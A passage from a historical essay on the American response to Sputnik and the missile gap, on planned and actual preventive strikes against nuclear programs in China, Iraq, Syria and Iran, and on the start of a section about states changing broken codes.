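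The report was secret, but in December the Washington Post published a summary by Chalmers Roberts, who wrote that the report showed the United States in the gravest danger in its history. Sprague later said that his deputy, William Foster, and Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, had organized the leak because they feared the president would ignore the recommendations.

### What the panel and LeMay said about striking first

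The panel concluded that the United States could make a "decisive" nuclear attack, meaning one that destroyed the enemy's ability to strike back or reduced its society to chaos. In a calm period, a surprise attack by either side might almost completely disarm the other's long-range bomber force. Once the Strategic Air Command was on alert, the panel wrote, the United States might never be so strong again, and this could be the best time to negotiate. The panel did not recommend attacking the Soviet Union, but its figures could equally have supported a preventive attack, which some Americans had called for in the early 1950s.

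General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded SAC until that summer, apparently had his own plan to strike first if the Soviets prepared to attack. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986), Sprague recalled visiting SAC's headquarters in September 1957. A map there showed how long each base's bombers had taken to get off the ground in a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that if radar gave the only warning, Soviet bombers would destroy every plane before it took off. LeMay was not worried. He said that his own reconnaissance flights would show him if Soviet planes were massing for an attack, and that he would then destroy them on the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered, "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy."

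LeMay's plan would have been preemption, since he meant to wait for signs of an imminent attack. It would also have let one general start a nuclear war on his own reading of the evidence. Sprague told nobody at the time and was relieved that somebody was prepared to do it.

LeMay may not have said exactly this. Jerome Wiesner, another member of the panel, remembered a much less alarming remark, that LeMay's job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room. But the records contradict Sprague's memory on other points. He recalled that only Dulles commented on the report at the November 7 meeting, though the minutes show that Eisenhower spoke at length. He also recalled that within a week a third of SAC's planes were in the air around the clock. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's*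 (1959), the service was still only testing an airborne alert in February 1959. Sprague was right about the main problem, however, and the minutes confirm that he told Eisenhower how few bombers could have taken off in time.

### What the United States did

Much of what Americans remember as the response to Sputnik had begun before it.

| Response | Date | Money | New or already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
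| Bomber alert | From October 1957 | Part of the defense budget | Already planned |
| Johnson's Senate hearings | November 25, 1957, to January 1958 | None of note | New |
| Faster missile programs | From winter 1957–58 | Much of a $2 billion defense increase | Already under way |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 7, 1958 | Part of the defense budget | New |
| NASA | Opened October 1, 1958 | About $340 million at the start | New agency, mostly existing staff |
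| National Defense Education Act | September 2, 1958 | $1.6 billion over four years in Eisenhower's education proposals | Planning had begun |
| National Science Foundation grants | Fiscal year 1959 | $134 million, up from $40 million | Existing agency, much enlarged |

Concern about the danger to the bombers predated Sputnik. RAND's *Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* had analyzed it in 1956, and SAC formally began keeping some bombers ready on the ground on October 1, 1957, three days before Sputnik's launch. The Gaither panel asked SAC to carry out this plan quickly, with planes able to leave within 7 to 22 minutes. Getting bombers off the ground faster made false alarms matter more. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* describes how Eisenhower's government worked out procedures for launching the planes on a warning and recalling them if it proved false.

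The Senate hearings were new, and they suited Johnson because a calm, bipartisan inquiry would make him look presidential while he competed with Symington for the next nomination. He called 73 witnesses. The head of Vanguard testified that his project could have beaten Sputnik if the government had given it higher priority. Quarles said that American missiles were ahead overall and that there had been no need to speed up any rocket program since October. Johnson replied sarcastically that Americans could then have their defense, eat their cake and even put whipped cream on it.

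On December 6, while the hearings were going on, Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite failed in front of the press. The rocket rose about a yard and exploded, which strengthened the critics' case. Newspapers called it "Flopnik". The Army then got its chance and put the satellite Explorer I into orbit on January 31. Explorer I helped scientists discover the radiation belts around the earth.

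Spending on missiles had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, so most of the increase came before Sputnik. Eisenhower then agreed to add about $2 billion to the defense budget, less than half the $4.7 billion that the Gaither panel's full program would have cost in its first year. He did not want many of the early Atlas and Titan missiles because crews had to fuel them just before launch, and the Air Force was developing a solid-fuel missile, Minuteman, that could stand ready in an underground silo.

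The change with the largest consequences abroad was a plan to base shorter-range missiles in more allied countries. These missiles could reach the Soviet Union only from nearby bases, and Washington had already promised some to Britain. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Governor Adams’ Office, White House, Washington* (1957), from late November, records Foster Dulles saying that one or two further squadrons on the European continent by the end of 1959 would be enough. NATO approved the idea in December, and Italy and Turkey eventually accepted Jupiter missiles.

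ARPA, a new office in the Defense Department, took charge of military space projects, partly because the Army, Navy and Air Force had been competing over them. Congress approved it as a temporary arrangement, and it soon lost most of its space work. It survived by funding long-range research, including the computer network that began operating in 1969 and led to the internet.

Eisenhower at first wanted to leave all space work with the military. He said he would rather have a good Redstone rocket than hit the moon, since the United States had no enemies there. James Killian, whom he had appointed after Sputnik as the first full-time presidential science adviser, persuaded him to support a civilian program. Many scientists feared that the Defense Department would limit space research to military aims. A civilian program would also look less threatening to other countries. The government built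 the new agency, NASA, from an existing aircraft research agency. According to NASA's account of its origins, 8,000 of its first 8,240 employees came from that agency.

Plans for the education act also predated the satellite. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided to put more effort into mathematics and science because Congress was unlikely to pay for new classrooms. Sputnik made the bill easy to pass. Eisenhower had proposed 10,000 college scholarships a year, but the House turned the $120 million for them into loans. Eisenhower didn't mind, since he had never been comfortable with the scholarships. The act also funded graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages.

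### The missile gap

The fear that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States became known as the missile gap. Official forecasts supported this fear. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was capable of having 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. In early 1960, they lowered their estimate to between 140 and 200 by mid-1961.

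Estimates of what a country can build are easy to mistake for estimates of what it will build. The analysts knew that the R-7 worked and that Soviet factories could make more of them, but not that Khrushchev had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile. The R-7 was enormous, its crews needed hours to prepare it and could not keep it fueled, and its large, exposed pad was easy to bomb.

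The Soviet Union had no ICBMs in service when the Gaither panel reported in November 1957, because its first ICBM base was not ready until about the end of 1959. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's foreword to the report overstates the number when it says there were probably fewer than a dozen.

U-2 pilots kept failing to find missile bases, but this did not settle the argument over the missile gap, because the bases might have been somewhere the pilots had not looked. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign that year.

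In August 1960 the United States recovered film from its first successful spy satellite, part of the Corona program. That satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts knew that a missile as large as the R-7 had to travel by rail, so they could concentrate on the land along railway lines. Over the next year, more satellites photographed most of the likely base sites. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four ICBMs on operational bases.

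On October 21, 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a public speech that, even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much nuclear force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. For four years Khrushchev had let others infer from Sputnik that he had a missile force he did not have, and Soviet officials now learned from the speech that Washington knew he did not have it.

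Kennedy sped up Polaris and Minuteman in the spring of 1961, before satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union did not lead in ICBMs, and he did not reverse those decisions afterward. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines, more than twice as many submarines as the Gaither panel had recommended. According to the State Department, Soviet ICBM deployments lagged behind American ones until the late 1960s.

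### Did this help lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. One explanation is that he wanted a quick way to offset the American build-up. The United States had roughly 170 ICBMs that October, and the Soviet Union had a few dozen at most. But the Soviets also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba. Moving some of them there was cheaper and faster than building new ICBMs.

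The argument is plausible, and Khrushchev's memoirs partly support it. He wrote that the missiles would have helped even out the balance of power, but that his main aim was to protect Cuba, which Cuban exiles had invaded with American support in April 1961. He had reason to expect another attempt.

It is also hard to say how much of the imbalance came from Sputnik. The United States had been developing Atlas, Titan and Polaris before October 1957, and its bombers already gave it a large advantage. Without the alarm over Sputnik, it would probably still have been ahead in 1962, though by less. Khrushchev's decision to build so few R-7s contributed as much to the gap as the alarm did, and his boasting helped prompt the American build-up that widened it.

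The Jupiter missiles in Turkey are a more direct link between the mobilization and the Cuban missile crisis. They were there because of decisions made in the months after Sputnik. Khrushchev complained about them before and during the crisis, and Kennedy privately promised to remove them as part of the settlement. The mobilization therefore probably contributed to the crisis, but Khrushchev had such good reason to fear for Cuba that it would be wrong to call the mobilization the main cause.

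### Productive mobilization or costly overreaction

People who now call a foreign advance in AI a "Sputnik moment" are usually thinking of the productive side of the American response. Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014) describes William Davidow, a student who heard about the launch in class and decided that he owed it to his country to become a scientist. He later ran Intel's microprocessor division. According to the same article, NASA received $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget. Most of this was for the race to the moon, which Kennedy began in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, so not all of the spending can be attributed to the first Sputnik.

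The Joint Committee's foreword gives the opposite verdict on the military side, calling the panel's view of Soviet capabilities unduly alarmist and finding that the larger arsenals produced an arms competition instead of stability. Sprague disagreed, maintaining in 1986 that the panel had been right about what mattered, Soviet military spending, and that the two countries' forces had become roughly equal in 1972, as it had expected. But the panel had placed the danger in 1959 and said that the risk would be unacceptable unless the United States acted at once, and a correct forecast about 1972 does not justify a crash program for 1959.

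The two verdicts mostly concern different parts of the response. A mistake about Soviet missiles did little to reduce the value of science teaching, research grants and a civilian space agency, which were useful whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead. Hundreds of extra missiles were worth their cost only if the threat was real. The bomber alert falls in between because it corrected a weakness that existed in 1957, since the Soviet Union already had bombers, but also increased the danger from a false alarm.

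*Sputnik and the Race for Space* quotes the historian Robert Divine's conclusion that events had fully justified Eisenhower's refusal to take hasty measures, but that Eisenhower had failed to convince Americans that all was well. This is fair, although convincing them was much harder than Divine's wording suggests. Eisenhower would not reveal his best evidence, his own intelligence agencies were forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles, and his opponents could gain votes by accepting those forecasts. Under those conditions, holding the increase to $2 billion was a considerable achievement.

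## Attacks on nuclear programs, planned and carried out: China, Iraq, Syria and Iran

The Corona satellites that disproved the missile gap also photographed China, where Mao Zedong had ordered work on an atomic bomb in January 1955. President Kennedy and his advisers spent much of 1963 considering whether to stop that work by force. President Johnson decided against it in September 1964, and China tested its bomb a month later. Israel and the United States later attacked nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran. In each case, a country with nuclear weapons was trying to stop a rival from catching up.

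### China, 1963–1964

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that his officials did more than talk about preventing one. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the CIA's director, John McCone, that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and that the United States should be ready to act unless the Chinese agreed to stop. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

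In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to pressure China. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, signed the covering memorandum. In 1957 he had apparently planned to strike Soviet bombers on his own authority, but he was much more cautious about China. He called open military force unrealistic because China might retaliate and because a government forced to sign a test ban might not keep to it. He thought Soviet approval would greatly reduce the risk of escalation.

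Washington had some reason to hope for Soviet approval. Moscow had helped the Chinese program at first, but the two governments fell out, and Soviet aid ended before a promised sample bomb arrived. In May Bundy suggested a private exchange of views to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say in nuclear decisions. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then wrote a paper setting out a series of steps, from Soviet persuasion of Beijing to joint American and Soviet air strikes. Barber thought Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or changed the NATO force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

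Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. He also told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Historians disagree about what "action" meant. Burr and Richelson think it could include force, while Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had nothing specific in mind. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He may also have refused because any leak would have damaged him throughout the communist world.

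The next possible partner was Taiwan, whose government still hoped to return to the mainland. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington in September and proposed sending commandos in American planes. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach somewhere as far away as Baotou, where the CIA thought China had a plutonium reactor, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. Even so, McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint planning group. That autumn a Taiwanese crew tried to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the reactor was running, because the Americans would not attack a running reactor. The flight failed. By mid-December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for bombing the Chinese plants with conventional weapons, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying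 a nuclear attack as well.

Until then, no civilian official had studied in detail what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, first examined what a Chinese bomb would change and concluded that it would matter little militarily. Chinese forces could not reach the United States, while American forces could reach China, so Beijing would probably use nuclear weapons first only if the Chinese mainland were under serious attack. In the bargaining model's terms, he expected only a small shift in power, which gave the United States little reason to fight. He was more worried that China's neighbors would lose confidence in American protection.

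In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. It covered four methods.

| Method | Johnson's objection |
|---|---|
| American air attack | Needed too many flights to destroy the targets completely |
| Taiwanese air attack | Taiwan lacked the means, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Agents already in China | There were none to use |
| About 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by air | Could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

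Even a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, and China would then probably rebuild underground and behind better air defenses. The United States could not be sure it had found all the plants, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson did see benefits, since without a Chinese bomb India would lose its most immediate reason to build one, and Japan might not follow. He still thought the threat did not justify the risks of an attack, except perhaps in response to major Chinese aggression.

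Bundy thought this analysis understated the political consequences. That December, George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. That was a reasonable warning about the 1970s or 1980s, but in 1964 China was still far from having a missile that could reach those cities.

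On September 15, 1964, Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." They left open an attack on the nuclear plants if war with China broke out for another reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about acting together. The president approved these recommendations the same day. Ten days later Bundy spoke to Dobrynin, who assumed China would get the bomb and thought it would have only a psychological effect in Asia.

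Lyndon Johnson had other reasons to wait. He was running for reelection as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, and he wanted to keep the fighting in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can say how much the election mattered, since Johnson had approved the overture to Moscow during the campaign.

China exploded its bomb on October 16, and the Americans were surprised to find uranium-235 in the radioactive debris. The CIA had been confident that China would use plutonium, and had misidentified the plant at Baotou, which made uranium compounds and fuel components. Analysts also believed that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January. A raid on Baotou, the target that American and Taiwanese planners discussed most, would therefore have left Lanzhou, the main source of the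 bomb's uranium, intact.

Some U.S. officials still considered preventive attacks after the test. In the spring of 1965 Paul Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, which they thought might be only a few years away. China first test-launched a missile from a submarine in the early 1980s.

Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear program would "undoubtedly" have done more harm than good. Nobody can be that certain about a war that did not happen, but China did not use its bomb to launch the aggression Kennedy feared, and President Nixon later treated its nuclear potential as a reason to seek better relations.

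### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later Moscow was considering an attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and the clashes spread along the border that summer. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Soviet officials also sounded out some of their allies.

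The American answer was discouraging. In early September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel turned into a massive breach of the peace. According to Burr and Richelson, the journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon nevertheless considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat. The soundings could have been either a real inquiry or a way to frighten Beijing, and letting the Americans know about them served both purposes. On September 11 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October. If the threat was a bluff, it helped persuade China to negotiate.

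By then a strike was much riskier than in 1964. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had a small number of weapons, some of which might survive an attack. It also had a very large army on a border more than 4,000 miles long. The Soviet Union was far stronger, but it could not expect a few air raids to end the conflict.

### Iraq and the raid on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. The reactor had not started operating, so the bombs did not spread large amounts of radioactivity. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid, records that Israeli leaders had first tried diplomatic pressure to delay Iraq's program while their officers prepared the attack. Iran had bombed the same site the previous September, soon after Iraq's invasion of Iran, but did little damage.

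Iraq could not easily retaliate because it was still fighting Iran. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel but imposed no sanctions.

Israel argued that destroying the reactor removed Iraq's most obvious route to a bomb, because a reactor can make plutonium and Iraq had no other reactor of that size. Iraq still had no nuclear weapons when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait ten years after the raid. Defenders of the raid believe Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had them by then.

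Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, disputes this, drawing partly on new evidence from Iraqi scientists. One of his objections is that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. It would also have been hard to use secretly, because French technicians worked at the site, France supplied the fuel, and international inspectors had access. Iraq could have expelled the technicians and inspectors, but that would have been a warning.

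The more serious objection is that the raid triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, as Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak*, drawing on new Iraqi sources. The raid also forced Iraqi scientists onto a harder and slower route. They tried to enrich uranium, in part by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. The program wasted a great deal of effort, but in her assessment, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb after a decade.

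Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, removing the reactor delayed him, because enrichment took longer. If he had no weapons program before 1981, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, the raid helped create the danger it was meant to prevent. Her evidence about the program is more direct than the defenders' guess about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. It does not completely settle the question, because a government with no weapons program may still buy a reactor to have the option of a bomb later.

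The war over Kuwait and the inspections afterward ended Iraq's nuclear program, though the raid's defenders also credit the raid for Iraq having no bomb in 1991. Iraq was close to one by then and might well have finished it if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait. Before the war, Western governments had failed to find much of the enrichment work. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief based on research in the journal International Security, warns that an attack can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

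### Syria and the raid on al-Kibar

Israel attacked again on September 6, 2007, bombing a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, that Israeli and American intelligence had identified as a reactor nearing completion. It closely resembled a North Korean reactor that made plutonium for weapons, and American officials later said that North Korea had helped Syria build it. Israel acted alone after President George W. Bush declined its request that the United States bomb the building. His intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but they had not found the other parts of a weapons program, such as a plant to extract the plutonium.

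Syria did not retaliate. It denied having a reactor and cleared away the ruins before inspectors could see them. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel did not officially confirm the attack until 2018. This silence probably helped prevent a war, because President Bashar al-Assad did not have to respond to a humiliation that neither government had acknowledged.

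Syria is not known to have revived its nuclear program or built another reactor after the strike. An opinion article, *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), asserts that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. That may be true of the ambitions, but Syria would have struggled to build a second reactor. It had depended on foreign help for the first, whereas Iraq had many trained nuclear scientists of its own and plenty of oil money. The raid had also exposed the project, so any second attempt would have been watched more closely. Civil war broke out in 2011, and Assad's government lost control of the area around the site for several years.

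The civil war makes it hard to measure what the raid achieved by itself. Syria had only three and a half years to start again before that war began, while Iraq had almost ten before the war over Kuwait. Even so, al-Kibar is the best case for preventive attack, because one raid destroyed the program's only known reactor and Syria could not easily replace it.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to two wars

Iran's program was much larger, and its opponents first tried to damage it without a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. It spread through computers and portable drives to the equipment controlling the centrifuges. It then changed their speed so that they wore out or broke, while operators saw recordings of normal readings. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States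 and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of the Stuxnet worm. It soon replaced them, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Stuxnet therefore set Iran back by months, or perhaps a year or two. Its great advantage was that Iran did not know whom to blame, or at first that it had been attacked. That advantage largely disappeared once engineers found the worm and could remove it.

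A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left it in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent uranium-235, close to the 90 percent usual in weapons. Pressure did not always slow the program. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran responded to a critical IAEA resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

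On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on June 13, the day Israel began bombing. On June 22 the United States attacked three nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The Israeli campaign ended on June 24. Iran had no nuclear weapon and no nuclear attack was imminent, so Israel's attack was preventive, although Israel called it preemptive.

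The second war began on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear sites, among many other targets. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Satellite pictures also showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station.

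In June the two governments reached an initial deal to end the war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the text that American officials read to journalists required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and waived sanctions without permanently ending them. The two governments were still negotiating in November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, the secretary of Iran's national security council repeats that no deal will include sending the uranium abroad.

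### What the inspectors know about Iran

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The June 2025 strikes affected seven that held nuclear material and a reactor under construction at Khondab. Iran reports that its new enrichment plant at Isfahan was also attacked. The IAEA confirmed that the strikes did not affect the other 13, which include a research reactor in Tehran.

| Part of the program | What is known |
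|---|---|
| Three enrichment plants working in June 2025, at Natanz and Fordow | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| Four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel | Affected in June 2025; current condition unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
| Bushehr power station | Working reactor undamaged; inspectors have access |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg on June 13, 2025; current amount and location unknown |
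| Centrifuges and workshops | Inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021 |

Iranian officials have said that the country stopped enriching uranium because of the physical damage from the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. They have a motive to say so while under threat of further attack, and inspectors have been unable to check. But the known plants were destroyed, so the statement is plausible, at least for enrichment at its previous scale.

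The most important unknown is what happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and at 60 percent there is less than one, so reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten. A small hidden plant could do the remaining enrichment if Iran still has the material and enough working centrifuges. Iran would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon.

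Iran had some warning and may have used it to prepare. As the bombing began, it told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials. In March 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at an entrance to the tunnels in February. Iran could have been moving the uranium, protecting it or working on the tunnels.

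The Isfahan enrichment plant may be in the same tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that nobody outside Iran knew. Iran could also rebuild at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies it as a possible site for anything from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium. The institute does not claim that enrichment has begun there.

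Because of the attacks, the outside world also lost much of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It agreed in September to a procedure for resuming inspections, then ended that agreement in November after another critical resolution. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* reported in June 2026 that the agency's findings had barely changed since before the second war. Inspectors could not get in, so the findings are little evidence of what that war destroyed.

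On November 13 the IAEA suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A week later, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The complaint was accurate, though the United States had taken part in the bombing that ended the inspections.

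The strikes on Iran destroyed much of its ability to enrich uranium, but they also made it much harder to find out whether enrichment has resumed. The United States and Israel attacked again only eight months after the first campaign. The second war also had other aims, but its timing suggests that they did not consider the nuclear problem solved.

### How common attacks are, and what predicts them

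Four countries are too few to show a pattern. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled data on every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They defined an attack as an official use of force aimed at delaying the target's acquisition of a bomb. In a later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann reports that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941.

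Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq bombed Bushehr in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A state at war has already taken on much of the political risk of attacking, so these cases make governments seem readier to bomb nuclear plants in peacetime than they are.

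Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack when they believe the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. One measure of this, violent conflict between the two states, has an estimated effect of 2.845 on the model's scale (standard error 1.006). The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result. Their check rules out a calculation error, but it does not test whether the original study chose the right cases.

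The study also found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This is surprising, because officials in 1964 discussed both at length. Part of the explanation may be that states with a strong reason to attack accept severe consequences, as Fuhrmann and Kreps argue. Deterrence is also hard to detect in such data. If retaliation looks so likely that leaders never seriously consider an attack, there may be no record that they were deterred.

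### When states attack

The cases differ in several ways that could have affected the decision.

| Case | Known targets | Position of the target | Main fear of retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Several, deep inland and partly misidentified | Large country with a possible Soviet ally | War in Asia; attacks on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Several | Small nuclear arsenal and a very large army | Nuclear retaliation or a long land war | Threats, no attack |
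| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | At war with Iran | Limited | One raid |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Much weaker than Israel | Missiles, or a war on Israel's border | One raid |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Many, some underground | Weakened air defenses and allies | Missiles; disruption of Gulf oil | Two campaigns |

A small number of known targets makes an attack easier. In Iraq and Syria, one raid could destroy the reactor that worried Israel. Planners of an attack on China needed many flights and still did not know which plant mattered most. But the attacks on Iran show that a larger program is not safe. The number of targets affects how much force an attacker needs and whether it will have to attack again.

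The target's weakness also matters, mostly relative to the attacker at the time. Iraq was a major military power in 1981, but its forces were tied down against Iran. Iran had long relied on its missiles and on Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon, to deter Israel. By June 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defenses. Iran's nuclear program had been a concern for more than twenty years, so these losses help explain why Israel attacked in 2025 and not earlier.

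The governments involved were deeply hostile to each other in every case, including the two in which no attack followed. American and Chinese soldiers had fought each other in Korea only a decade before Kennedy's officials began their planning. Hostility therefore helps explain why a government considers an attack, but it is less useful for predicting whether the government will carry one out. Estimates of what the bomb would change can matter just as much. Robert Johnson expected China to remain cautious, whereas Israeli leaders saw an Iraqi or Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence.

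The evidence on retaliation is the hardest to reconcile. Israel had fairly little to fear from Iraq in 1981, and it kept quiet about its attack on al-Kibar to make a Syrian response less likely, which suggests it took the risk seriously. Yet the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026 even though Iranian missiles had struck Israel in 2025, and the war then closed the Strait of Hormuz, an essential oil route. This supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that attackers will accept serious consequences. Their finding is weaker evidence about targets that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, because China in 1969 was the only target here that had them, and the Soviet Union did not attack it.

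## What governments did when they learned their codes were broken, 1923–1948

A state can respond to a rival's nuclear program by bombing its buildings. Code-breaking is the closest precedent for an AI advisor, and when a state learns that its messages are no longer secret, the natural response is to change its codes to deny the rival access.

Here the holder is the state that reads the messages, and the rival is the state that sends them. Germany adopted new ciphers after 1923, the Soviet Union in 1927 and again in 1948, and Japan after 1931. In the well-known accounts, disclosures drove these rivals to adopt better ciphers. That cause is less certain than the changes themselves, because governments also replace their codes routinely.

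### British memoirs and the Enigma machine

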